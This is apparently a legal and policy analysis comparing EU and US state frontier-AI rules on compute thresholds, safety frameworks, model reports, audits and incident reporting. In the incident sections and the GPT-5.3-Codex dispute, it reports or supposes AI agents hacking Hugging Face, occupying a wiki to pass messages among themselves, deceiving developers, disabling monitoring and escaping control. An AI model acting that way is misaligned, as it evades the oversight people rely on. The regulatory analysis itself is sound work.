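A start-up with $80 million in revenue and no wealthy parent sells this model in Europe and all three states. It is a frontier developer but not a large one. Before launch, it must publish a short report giving its website, a way to contact it, the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California and Illinois also require it to protect whistleblowers. It does not need a safety framework, an audit, internal-use summaries or a disclosure statement.

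Secondary sources disagree about which frontier developers must include summaries of risk assessments in their reports. Gluck lists the summaries for every frontier developer, while METR lists them only for large ones. METR is right for Illinois, where the statute explicitly limits the requirement to large developers.

The start-up's remaining state duties may have little force. According to Gluck, California's Attorney General can seek civil penalties only from large frontier developers. The penalty clause in the engrossed version of the Illinois bill, which preceded final passage, had the same limit. In the EU, by contrast, the start-up has the same Article 55 duties as a company fifty times its size, and South Korea's safety duties do not depend on revenue either.

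The White House Accord adds nothing to any of the three cases unless the developer is one of its six signatories.

### Most Claude models fall below the state threshold

The first of these models may be the most typical. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, on fewer than 10^26 operations. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a further line that "in many cases they used considerably less" and reports that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other work after the initial training. State law counts that work too, so Kaplan's figure can be compared directly with the legal threshold.

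This does not exempt Anthropic from the state laws. A company becomes a frontier developer by training, or starting to train, a single model above 10^26. Kaplan's statement covers only "most" released models, so several could still exceed the threshold, and one large internal model would also be enough. A commenter on the LessWrong post guessed that the Mythos and Fable models exceed the threshold, probably along with Opus 5.5, and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 do not.

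Once a company has crossed the threshold, it remains bound as a developer to maintain a framework, file disclosure statements, protect whistleblowers and, in Illinois from 2028, hire an auditor. But the framework need only cover its frontier models, and the duties to publish model reports and report incidents apply to each model separately. No state requires a model report or an incident report for a Claude model below 10^26 operations. If someone died after such a model escaped Anthropic's control, the company would have no duty to tell Cal OES, whereas the Code of Practice gives a signatory ten days to report a death to the AI Office. Even for a model above the threshold, a developer must report only qualifying incidents. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to California, the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's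 agents did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

The public may learn less than regulators about a model between the two thresholds. The Code's model reports go to the AI Office, and a signatory must publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. So the model could be among the most capable on sale without any of these laws guaranteeing a public account of its risks, though its developer could still publish one voluntarily.

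A competitor that kept every model below 10^26 operations would have no duties under the state laws, whatever its revenue. Better algorithms make it easier to stay below that threshold. Crowell & Moring cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Kaplan writes that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high, which casts some doubt on such counts.

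Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports further evidence that training measures can miss gains in capability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training, but their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index rose from 130 to 133 to 140. This is a stronger argument against a threshold based on pretraining loss than against one based on total compute, because the state definitions count compute used for reinforcement learning.

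Lowering the state threshold to 10^25 would close most of the gap. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposed a cut-off at that level on 30 November, arguing that it would burden smaller developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he compared it with leading models, which he put at roughly 10^27 operations. Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakens that comparison, at least for Anthropic. The concern about small companies is more serious, but a revenue test like the one in the state laws would address much of it. A power to designate individual models, like the Commission's, could also cover efficient models below any fixed threshold, although developers would find it harder to predict which models would be designated.

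### Do differences in scope create conflicts?

A difference in scope cannot by itself create a genuine conflict. If law B does not cover a model, it permits everything the company might do with that model. P(B) then contains every option, so P(A) ∩ P(B) equals P(A), and the company can satisfy both laws by obeying law A.

The imagined company still has extra work to do. It needs a running compute total for each model under both counting methods, a record of where its staff use unreleased models, and its affiliates' revenue for the previous year. It could avoid much of the work of sorting its models by treating every model above 10^25 operations as covered everywhere, but it would then write some reports that no state requires.

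Tension could still arise if the company tries to persuade the Commission that its 3 × 10^26 model poses no systemic risk, because California would still require it to publish a summary of the model's catastrophic-risk assessments. Both documents could be accurate, since the EU and California define the risks differently. But if the California summary described serious dangers, the Commission would have good reason to question the company's request.

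## Can one safety framework satisfy every law?

The Code of Practice and the three state laws all call for the imagined company to have a safety framework, although the Illinois duty doesn't start until 2028. One framework can meet all four sets of requirements, because none of them prohibits anything that another requires. The company would follow the Code on most points, where it is stricter, and the state laws on a few, chiefly publication. The main risk of using a single framework is that the states can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, possibly including promises it made only to satisfy the EU.

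### Ten topics in three states

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the part of SB 53 that deals with frameworks, lists ten topics. A large frontier developer must describe how it:

- uses national and international standards and industry best practice;
- sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and tests models against them;
- applies safeguards in response to the results;
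- reviews risks and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- updates the framework;
- protects unreleased model weights against theft and tampering;
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
- makes sure through internal governance that staff carry all this out;
- manages risks from internal use.

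The Illinois and New York legislatures adopted the same list, but New York changed the sentence that introduces it. California and Illinois call for a description of how a developer "approaches" each topic. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, calls for a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" each topic.

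Morrison Foerster treats California's and New York's framework duties as identical, while Kodama and Chen say that New York requires more detail. The wording of New York's act supports Kodama and Chen, but the act doesn't specify how much detail is enough. New York's new office can also add reporting and publication requirements by rule, so the states' requirements could diverge. For now, a framework detailed enough for New York should satisfy California and Illinois too. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws a "de facto national compliance standard", since developers will offer the same models across the country.

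### How the Code differs from the state laws

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out what a framework must contain. The table groups the three state laws because they differ little.

| Topic | Code of Practice | State laws | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Four named risks, including harmful manipulation, plus others the company identifies | Catastrophic harm through weapons assistance, autonomous attacks and crimes, or loss of control | Divergence |
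| Thresholds | Measurable tiers, at least one not yet reached, with forecasts | Capability thresholds; tiers optional | Divergence |
| Decision to proceed | Only if the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin | A description of how the company reviews risks and safeguards | Divergence |
| Safeguards | Those needed at each tier, robust against deliberate attack | A description of how the company applies them | Divergence |
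| Weight security | A security goal that covers at least insiders and non-state attackers | A description of the company's practices | Divergence |
| Governance | Clear responsibilities for managing risk | Practices that make sure staff follow the framework | Duplication |
| Incident response | A separate commitment outside the framework | A required topic in the framework | Divergence |
| Internal use | Part of the general risk assessment | A required topic in the framework | Divergence |
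| Regular review | Every 12 months, or sooner if needed | At least once a year | Duplication |
| Reasons for changes | A changelog for every update | A justification for every material change | Duplication |
| Deadline after a change | Five business days, to the AI Office | 30 days, to the public | Divergence |
| Publication | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce risk | The whole framework, with limited redactions | Divergence |

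The Code and the state laws differ most in the risks they cover. Signatories to the Code must assess harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do. No state law has a matching category. A model's role in a campaign to deceive millions of voters would count as a risk under the Code but would rarely fit the state definition, which requires mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident of a listed kind.

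The two sets of rules also define cyber risk differently. The Code covers models that make it easier for people to carry out large attacks, while the state laws cover a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Under the Code, for example, a company has to consider the risk that a criminal gang will use its model to find software flaws and then break into hospital networks itself. It probably doesn't have to consider that risk under state law. The state laws also list murder, assault, extortion and theft by a model acting on its own. The Code doesn't list these crimes separately, though a signatory should find them when it looks for further risks to public safety and security.

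A company could satisfy California's law with a fairly general description of its thresholds. The Code requires measurable tiers, and the company must estimate when it will build a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it critical that companies define the tiers in advance, because they then cannot relax their standards just before a launch. Each company still decides how much risk is acceptable.

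The Code sets a minimum level of security for model weights, but California does not. Under the Code, a company must at least plan for outside attackers roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The Code exempts models less capable than one anybody can already download.

Governance is easier to combine. The Code suggests that a board committee oversee risk management, that the executives who run research or products be responsible for the risks, and that another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitor them. Describing that arrangement would also cover the states' governance topic.

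A framework written only for the Code could fail to meet state requirements in the United States. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample text for a hypothetical developer, interprets the Code as requiring a framework to describe how the company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and secures its models. The Code covers incident reporting in a separate commitment, so a company could leave it out of its European framework. The states require frameworks to cover incident reporting and to give a specific account of internal use.

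The deadlines for changes are compatible. If the imagined company approves a material change on Monday 1 March 2027, it must give the AI Office the new version by 8 March and publish it by 31 March. One changelog can serve both purposes, since the Code also calls for reasons for each update.

The company can also work from one master copy. The AI Office receives the framework without redactions, while the version on the company's website can have the limited redactions that state law allows. The company must describe and justify each redaction and keep the full text for five years. CSET criticises the Code for guaranteeing little public disclosure. California's SB 53 requires publication on the open web, so Europeans may learn more about a company's framework through that law than the Code alone would ensure.

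### What companies have published

METR's example framework covers the EU and Californian topics in one document. It draws mainly on the Code, and a key shows whether each passage comes from EU rules, SB 53 or neither. When METR revised the August 2025 version that November to account for SB 53, it added sections on internal-use reports and a changelog but kept most of the other headings. This supports starting from the EU text and adding the Californian topics. But parts of the example are placeholders, no regulator has approved it, and METR warns that it may not fully comply with the rules.

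Anthropic uses one document for several laws and another for its own policy. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and "other regulatory requirements". It kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary account of what it considers best practice, even where that differs from the law. According to the announcement, the compliance framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI, and loss of control. The announcement does not mention harmful manipulation, which Anthropic must assess as a signatory of the Code. The company has to describe its approach to that risk in this framework or in another document.

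OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. It already had a Preparedness Framework, which sets capability thresholds for its models, so it also appears to use separate documents instead of one core text with annexes.

Most companies would have to add manipulation to their existing policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of twelve developers in December 2025. Only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA listed manipulation among the risks they covered.

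### Promises for Brussels, penalties in Sacramento

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster, and the engrossed Illinois bill has the same limits. Once all three laws apply in full, a first breach could cost a developer up to $3 million and a repeat up to $7 million, if each state counted each breach as one violation.

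Much of what the Code requires is optional in California until a company puts it in its published framework. The Code requires "trigger points", the moments in a model's development when the company will run lighter tests. METR's example includes a promise to run these tests at each doubling of effective compute, a measure that also reflects better training methods. SB 53 requires no such schedule, but if the imagined company copies this promise into its published framework and then skips a test, California can seek a penalty.

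The two laws are in tension here. The company can obey both by keeping its promise, but every detail it adds for the AI Office gives it another way to break SB 53. The Code's yearly review increases the risk because a signatory must check whether it has followed its framework and identify any failures and their causes. An honest review could therefore document a breach that the states penalise.

It is less clear whether a state could enforce a promise about manipulation. New York and Illinois define a safety framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. A company could argue that a chapter on manipulation falls outside that definition, even if it is in the same file as the company's catastrophic-risk protocols.

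The same definition could work against a company that keeps separate documents, because it depends on a document's content rather than its title. A state could argue that a "voluntary" policy on biological weapons is part of the legal framework. Even if that argument failed, all three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and this prohibition applies to any document, including a voluntary policy such as Anthropic's.

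### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over a developer's own promises arose a few weeks after SB 53 took effect and concerned OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. EU rules were not involved, but a promise written to satisfy them could cause the same kind of dispute.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity category in the framework. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the necessary safeguards. The group said that a model in this category needed special safeguards against misalignment, such as deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

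OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this reading in the safety report it released with the model. OpenAI also said, based on indirect tests and the judgement of its internal experts, that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy, though it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability.

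The critics disputed both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove that the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The group added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so Nolan's report leaves the legal question open.

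OpenAI's defence works only if it read the framework and assessed the model correctly. An honest mistake about the framework might not excuse it, because SB 53's exception for false statements made reasonably and in good faith does not cover breaches of the framework itself. A court could still consider an honest mistake when setting the penalty, which depends on the violation's severity.

It could also matter that OpenAI published its explanation in the safety report rather than in the framework. OpenAI had no need to amend the framework if the report only explained what the framework already meant. But if the report materially changed the rule, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days.

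### Vaguer promises or regional annexes?

A developer could reduce this risk by promising less. If its framework said only that it tests models "at appropriate times", a state would find it hard to prove a breach. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, similarly said that SB 53 sets a low floor, because a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and doesn't lie about it.

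The imagined company has little room to keep its framework vague. New York requires detail, and the Code requires measurable tiers and a justification for each trigger point. With $4 billion in turnover, the company could face an EU fine of up to $120 million for breaching the AI Act, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Weakening the European content to avoid the smaller penalty would make little sense, unless a court might count one failure as many violations. Unclear wording also doesn't reliably protect a company. OpenAI's critics accused it of a breach anyway, and it had to defend both its interpretation and its conduct. Vague frameworks would also defeat much of the purpose of SB 53.

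Regional annexes are a better answer for requirements that exist only in the EU. The company would publish a core text on the risks that all the laws cover and put the European additions in an annex, a design that drug companies already use. The annex could cover manipulation, forecasts of future capabilities and models below the states' compute threshold. It would state that it describes compliance with EU law and is not part of the framework that state law requires. A state attorney general could dispute this, but the company would have a good argument where the annex covers risks outside the state definition.

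An annex is less suitable for risks that all the laws share. If the company moved its tiers for biological weapons into an unpublished European annex and left only general language in the core, it could breach New York's duty to describe its thresholds in detail. CSET thinks developers are unlikely to build different models for different jurisdictions because training is expensive. If so, most safeguards will be the same everywhere, and if the company described them differently to EU and California regulators, a regulator could reasonably ask whether one description was misleading.

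The core text should therefore say, for each promise, which models are covered, what conditions apply and who can approve an exception. OpenAI could have avoided the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex with one sentence stating whether the safeguards applied to every model with high cyber risk or only to those that were also highly autonomous. When a company can no longer keep a promise, it can amend the framework before it acts and then publish the change and its reasons. The Code limits such amendments by requiring signatories to keep their frameworks at the state of the art, which goes beyond ordinary best practice.

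### What Meta's refusal to sign changes

Since Meta has not signed the Code, it does not have to follow the Code's rules on tiers, forecasts, changelogs or the five-day deadline. It could write its public framework for the American states and explain separately to the AI Office how its measures satisfy the AI Act, using the point-by-point comparison that the Commission recommends to non-signatories. If the comparison explained existing measures without making new promises, a state would probably find it harder to enforce as a safety framework, and Meta would face less risk that commitments made for Europe become enforceable in California.

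The Act's duties still apply to Meta, and CSET expects the Code to indicate how much depth and rigour the EU wants from companies that comply in other ways. CSET says signing the Code gives companies a "presumption of conformity", but according to the European Commission's text, following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a company has met its duties.

Meta would also have to explain gaps in its framework. In METR's December 2025 comparison, the framework covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, but not manipulation or loss of control. Meta could explain its approach to manipulation to the AI Office alone. But loss of control is also part of the state definition of catastrophic risk, so Meta must address it in its published framework whether or not it signs the Code.

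## Must model reports, registrations and audits be done separately for each regulator?

A safety framework covers all of a company's frontier models, while most other filings concern one model, one quarter or the company's owners. The imagined company has to make these filings separately because they go to different offices, but can do most of the testing and writing once. Outside checks are harder to combine because the Code of Practice, Illinois law and the White House Accord each call for outsiders to examine something different.

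### One model from training to release

Suppose the company finishes training a new model in January 2027, lets its engineers use it from February, and launches it in Europe and the United States on Monday 12 April. During training, it told the Commission that the model would pass the EU's compute threshold, and it filed its disclosure statements in New York and Illinois before 1 January. The timing of the remaining filings depends on when the model reaches each stage.

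| Filing | Recipient | Timing | Content | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure statements | New York and Illinois, separately | By 1 January 2027; in New York, renewed every two years or after a material change | In New York: names, addresses, owners and contacts | Both states publish a list of filers |
| Internal-use risk summaries | Cal OES, New York and Illinois | Every three months, or on another schedule | Summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | No |
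| State transparency report | The public | Before or at launch | Basic facts about the model, with summaries of risk assessments and results | Yes, with limited redactions |
| Model report under the Code | AI Office | By the EU launch, with a possible short extension | Full account of risks, tests and safeguards, and the case for release | No, except a summary where needed to assess or reduce risk |

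The first internal-use summary to cover this model could fall due before the public has heard of it.

### Model reports

The Code's model report is by far the longest of these documents. The company must explain why it considers the risks acceptable, what safety margin it has left and what would change its judgement. For each relevant test, it includes at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs so the AI Office can interpret the results itself. It also attaches any available reports from outside evaluators.

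The state report can be much shorter. California requires summaries of the risk assessments and their results, how much third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps the company took under its framework. New York's list is almost word for word the same. Both states also accept a system card that contains this information. The company can therefore write the EU report first and draw its system card from it, adding details such as supported languages and any risks that only the states list.

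The deadlines can reverse that order. The Code lets a company deliver the full report up to 15 business days after launch if it supplies an interim version and the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith. If a model launched on 12 April, the full report would be due by 3 May. The states offer no such extension, so a company that used all of it would publish its conclusions three weeks before finishing the document that supports them. The extension is safe to use only if the test results are final by launch.

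Updates also follow different rules. The states require a new report when a company deploys a "substantially modified version" of a model, and the company's framework must explain how it decides what qualifies. The Code requires an update when something seriously undermines the case for release, and at least every six months for a company's most capable models, with some exceptions. If outsiders found a way to bypass a model's safeguards, the company might have to update its report under the Code even though the model had not changed and no state required a new report.

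### Internal-use summaries

California takes these summaries through an online portal that Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes as confidential. The portal also accepts incident reports from developers and the public.

In California, a developer can replace the three-month schedule with another reasonable one by telling Cal OES in writing. In New York, it can only request a different schedule, and the state's office has to agree. If the imagined company chose to report every six months in California, it would still owe New York a summary every three months until the office agreed to a change. Sending every state the same quarterly summary avoids the problem.

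Confidentiality is slightly less certain in New York. The New York State Senate exempted reports on internal use from public-records requests, but the exemption refers to section 1421 of the law, while the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. This looks like a drafting error. A court would probably still apply the exemption, because the law also requires the office to receive the summaries confidentially and limit access to them.

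The office may also pass the summaries to other government bodies. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would help states that receive no reports of their own, but it would not by itself excuse a developer from filing in California or Illinois.

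### Registration and ownership

New York requires an administrative registration that California's law does not. The state's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) has opened registration ahead of the 1 January deadline, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act.

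Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it or did so in the previous five years, while a publicly traded one must name only owners of 50 per cent or more. If the imagined company is private and a new investor buys 6 per cent in a funding round, the company probably has to renew its statement, because a material change in the reported information triggers a renewal.

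Failing to file, or to correct false information, can cost $1,000 a day on top of other penalties. The law keeps contact persons' names off the published list of filers but has no such provision for owners. Its specific exemption from public-records requests doesn't mention disclosure statements either, so investors' names may not stay private.

KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) notes that Illinois's emergency management agency will also publish a list of the developers that have filed there. The company can reuse facts such as its address and legal names, but registering in one state does not register it in the other.

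### Three kinds of outside check

| | Code of Practice | Illinois SB 315 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | How dangerous is this model? | Has the company complied with the framework requirements? | Are the model and the company's controls safe? |
| Timing | Before release, with exceptions | Every year from 2028 | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing |
| Standard | State-of-the-art model tests | The statute and the company's own framework | Minimum internal standards, due by 31 January 2027 |
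| Who receives the findings | AI Office | The public and two state offices, in redacted form | No recipient named in the dated commitments |

The Code requires qualified outside evaluators to test a model for systemic risks, in addition to the company's own tests. The company can skip the outside tests if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator.

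KPMG says that a company that first qualifies as a large developer after Illinois's audit duty begins has 90 days to hire an auditor. Within 30 days of receiving each audit report, a large developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report, and send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. Dunne writes in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) that no other American jurisdiction requires such an audit.

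The Accord is less specific. According to The Jerusalem Post, its six signatories agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" and to announce a process for controls that keep models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways". Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

#### Could one auditor do all three?

None of the three sets of rules appears to stop a company from hiring the same firm for all of them. A single firm would know the company better and would need to learn its systems only once. But it would still have to answer three separate questions, and a good answer to one would not settle the others. For example, a model can pass every test for biological risk even though the company ran the tests two months later than its framework promised, and a company can follow a weak framework perfectly and still release a dangerous model.

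The first difficulty with using one auditor for everything is independence. The Accord's signatories have to hire their auditor a month before their minimum standards for internal controls are due, so an auditor hired in December might help write those standards in January. If a signatory then built the standards into its framework and hired the same firm for the Illinois audit, the firm would be judging its own advice. To avoid this, the company should keep the auditor out of the drafting or hire another firm for Illinois.

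In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece on what its headline calls a "giant loophole" in the Accord, Desai (2026) asks who audits the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter requirements for auditors. The question is still fair, because the Accord's dated commitments do not define independence or set qualifications. Dunne describes a draft federal bill under which a federal body would license organisations to audit the development of large models. If the EU and Illinois accepted the same licences, a developer could choose one firm with more confidence, but neither would have to accept them.

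Evaluators and auditors also need different access. To test the worst a model can do, evaluators may need a version with few safeguards and a view of its internal reasoning. An auditor checking compliance with a framework needs dated decisions, test logs, minutes and interviews with staff, but often doesn't need access to the model. A firm with both kinds of access would be an attractive target for anyone who wanted to steal the developer's secrets.

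One set of tests can serve all three purposes better than one auditor can. Suppose an outside laboratory tests the April model for help with biological weapons in February 2027, and the company keeps the full record. The company can give the AI Office the results and sample outputs, summarise the results in its system card, and show the Accord's auditor how the safeguards performed. If its framework commits it to running the same test on later models, the Illinois auditor can check in 2028 that the company ran it on time and acted on the results. The company duplicates work only if it orders the test again for each reader.

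New York may add another reviewer. 張 (2026), in *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*, reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review the frameworks that companies submit. Because the centre would work with the regulator, a report from a company's own auditor might inform the centre's review but would be unlikely to replace it.

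### The AI Office's requests of August 2026

A regulator can ask for more information even after a developer has submitted every required filing. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties.

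Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described what the Commission asked developers in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It asked how they protect their models against theft by people or AI, including how they physically secure their infrastructure. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

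A developer that follows the Code should already have covered most of this in its framework and model reports. The requests are therefore some evidence that the AI Office wants more than the standard filings, though they may have been prompted by security incidents at several large laboratories only weeks earlier. Virkkunen also said that some providers received no request because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months.

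The Commission wrote to more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen said it had contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

A company that ignores a request can receive a second one and then a fine. The AI Act also allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, so copying an old model report into a reply is risky if the model has changed since. The company in this example would do better to keep the evidence behind each report, such as security reviews and contracts with evaluators, ready to send.

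### The same facts in public and confidential versions

The company will report some information about the April model in two versions. The AI Office receives the detailed test results, and the public receives a summary. State offices receive confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, while the public framework describes how the company manages those risks. From 2028, there will also be full and redacted versions of the Illinois audit report.

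Reports under different laws may lawfully differ in detail. The states let developers redact their published reports where federal or state law requires it, but make no such allowance for foreign law. If a European law required a developer to keep a detail secret, the developer could usually leave it out of its published summary, because the states do not require full test results.

The AI Office, by contrast, receives the model report without redactions unless national security law requires them. It may therefore see passages that the company redacts in California. This creates no conflict, because sharing a trade secret with a regulator in confidence does not make it public. But if the company redacted a result from its California report and published it in a version for New York, it would struggle to show that the redaction was necessary. Publishing one report for all three states removes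 that risk.

Tension is more likely to come from the wording of conclusions. For example, the public report might say that the model "did not reach" the company's threshold for biological risk, while the model report says that two of five tests were inconclusive and that the company released the model because its safeguards left a sufficient margin. Both statements could be literally true, but a reader of the public report would think the evidence was stronger than it was, so a state could treat that report as materially misleading. The company would struggle to use the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith if it had described the uncertainty accurately to another regulator in the same week.

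The states' ban on misleading statements, read literally, also covers what a developer tells the AI Office, so California could treat an overconfident model report as a violation even if the public summary was accurate. The developer can lower this risk by stating each main conclusion and its uncertainty in the same words in every document, and varying only the supporting detail. It should also date each conclusion and name the model version, because a quarterly summary written in June may properly differ from a system card published in April.

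## Can one incident report meet every deadline?

A company can plan its model reports around a launch, but it can't predict when someone will break into its servers. From January 2027, a single incident could oblige the imagined company to report to five offices: the AI Office, Cal OES, DIGIT in New York, and Illinois's emergency management agency and Attorney General. It can't send them all the same form, because the AI Office asks for much more than the states do, but it can base every report on one investigation. None of these laws sets an earliest date for reporting, so the company can comply with all of them by filing every report by the first deadline.

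### Which incidents must a company report?

The three states share one definition of a critical safety incident. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's act all list the same four events:

- someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results;
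- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Gluck's comparison of California and New York adds loss of property to the third event, but the enacted laws do not.

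Three state reports on one event will be nearly the same because the states use the same definition. The states also ask for the same four things on their reporting forms: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model.

The EU definition has a different purpose. Article 3(49) of the AI Act applies to AI systems of every kind, including recruitment software and medical devices, so it lists types of harm and not types of model behaviour. As DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of these results:

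- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined and that companies have widely criticised them. The Commission has drafted guidance on incident reporting, but the law firm Freshfields says it covers only high-risk AI systems, not the reports that developers of general-purpose models send to the AI Office.

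Some events are therefore reportable only to the EU or only to the states. If a chatbot's medical advice contributed to one patient's death, the developer would owe the AI Office a report. The states would probably require no report, because nobody lost control of the model and one death is far below the level of a catastrophic risk. If a model instead secretly disabled its monitoring and nobody was hurt, that could be a critical safety incident in all three states, but the EU definition requires some harm.

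OpenAI has already reported an event of the second sort to the Commission. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes how the company's agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months in 2026, wrote roughly 18,000 posts and used the site to pass messages to one another. The Commission would not say when it received the report. TNW points out that no deadline obviously applied, because nobody had stolen anything or shown any measurable harm.

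Theft of model weights is another case where the duty to report is unclear. The Code of Practice sets signatories a deadline for reporting a "serious cybersecurity breach" and counts any unauthorised access to securely stored weights as exfiltration. The Act's list of harms has no such category, and under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail over the Code's. A signatory could therefore argue that it need not report a theft that has harmed nobody. That would be a considerable risk, because the Code explicitly names weight theft and the AI Office could treat the loss of the weights as serious harm to property.

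### Deadlines, recipients and contents

The European rules in the table come from the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of that part of the Code. The New York rules come from the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026).

| | Code of Practice | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock starts | When the company becomes aware of its model's involvement | When it discovers the incident | When it determines that an incident occurred, or learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief | When it learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief |
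| Deadline | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Imminent danger of death or serious injury | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same as California | Same as California |
| Recipient | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Cal OES | DIGIT | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| First report | Seven items | Four short items | Four short items | Three short items, with a fourth on the form |
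| Follow-up | Updates at least every four weeks, then a final report | Optional amended report | Optional amended report | Optional amended report |

The Code's shortest deadline, two days, is for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and ten to report a death. It has 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. It must report even if it only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to the harm. The deadlines do not apply in exceptional circumstances, which the Code does not define.

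The Code's deadlines bind only its signatories. The Act itself requires a report "without undue delay", so Meta, which has not signed the Code, has no fixed number of days. However, the AI Office could well use the Code's deadlines when judging whether Meta was late.

The first report to the AI Office covers the dates of the incident, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the available evidence, the company's response, and any action the company recommends that the authorities take. The company can leave the root cause analysis and any related patterns, such as earlier near misses, for later. It must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution, which the Code defines as when the company has taken measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to reduce the related risks.

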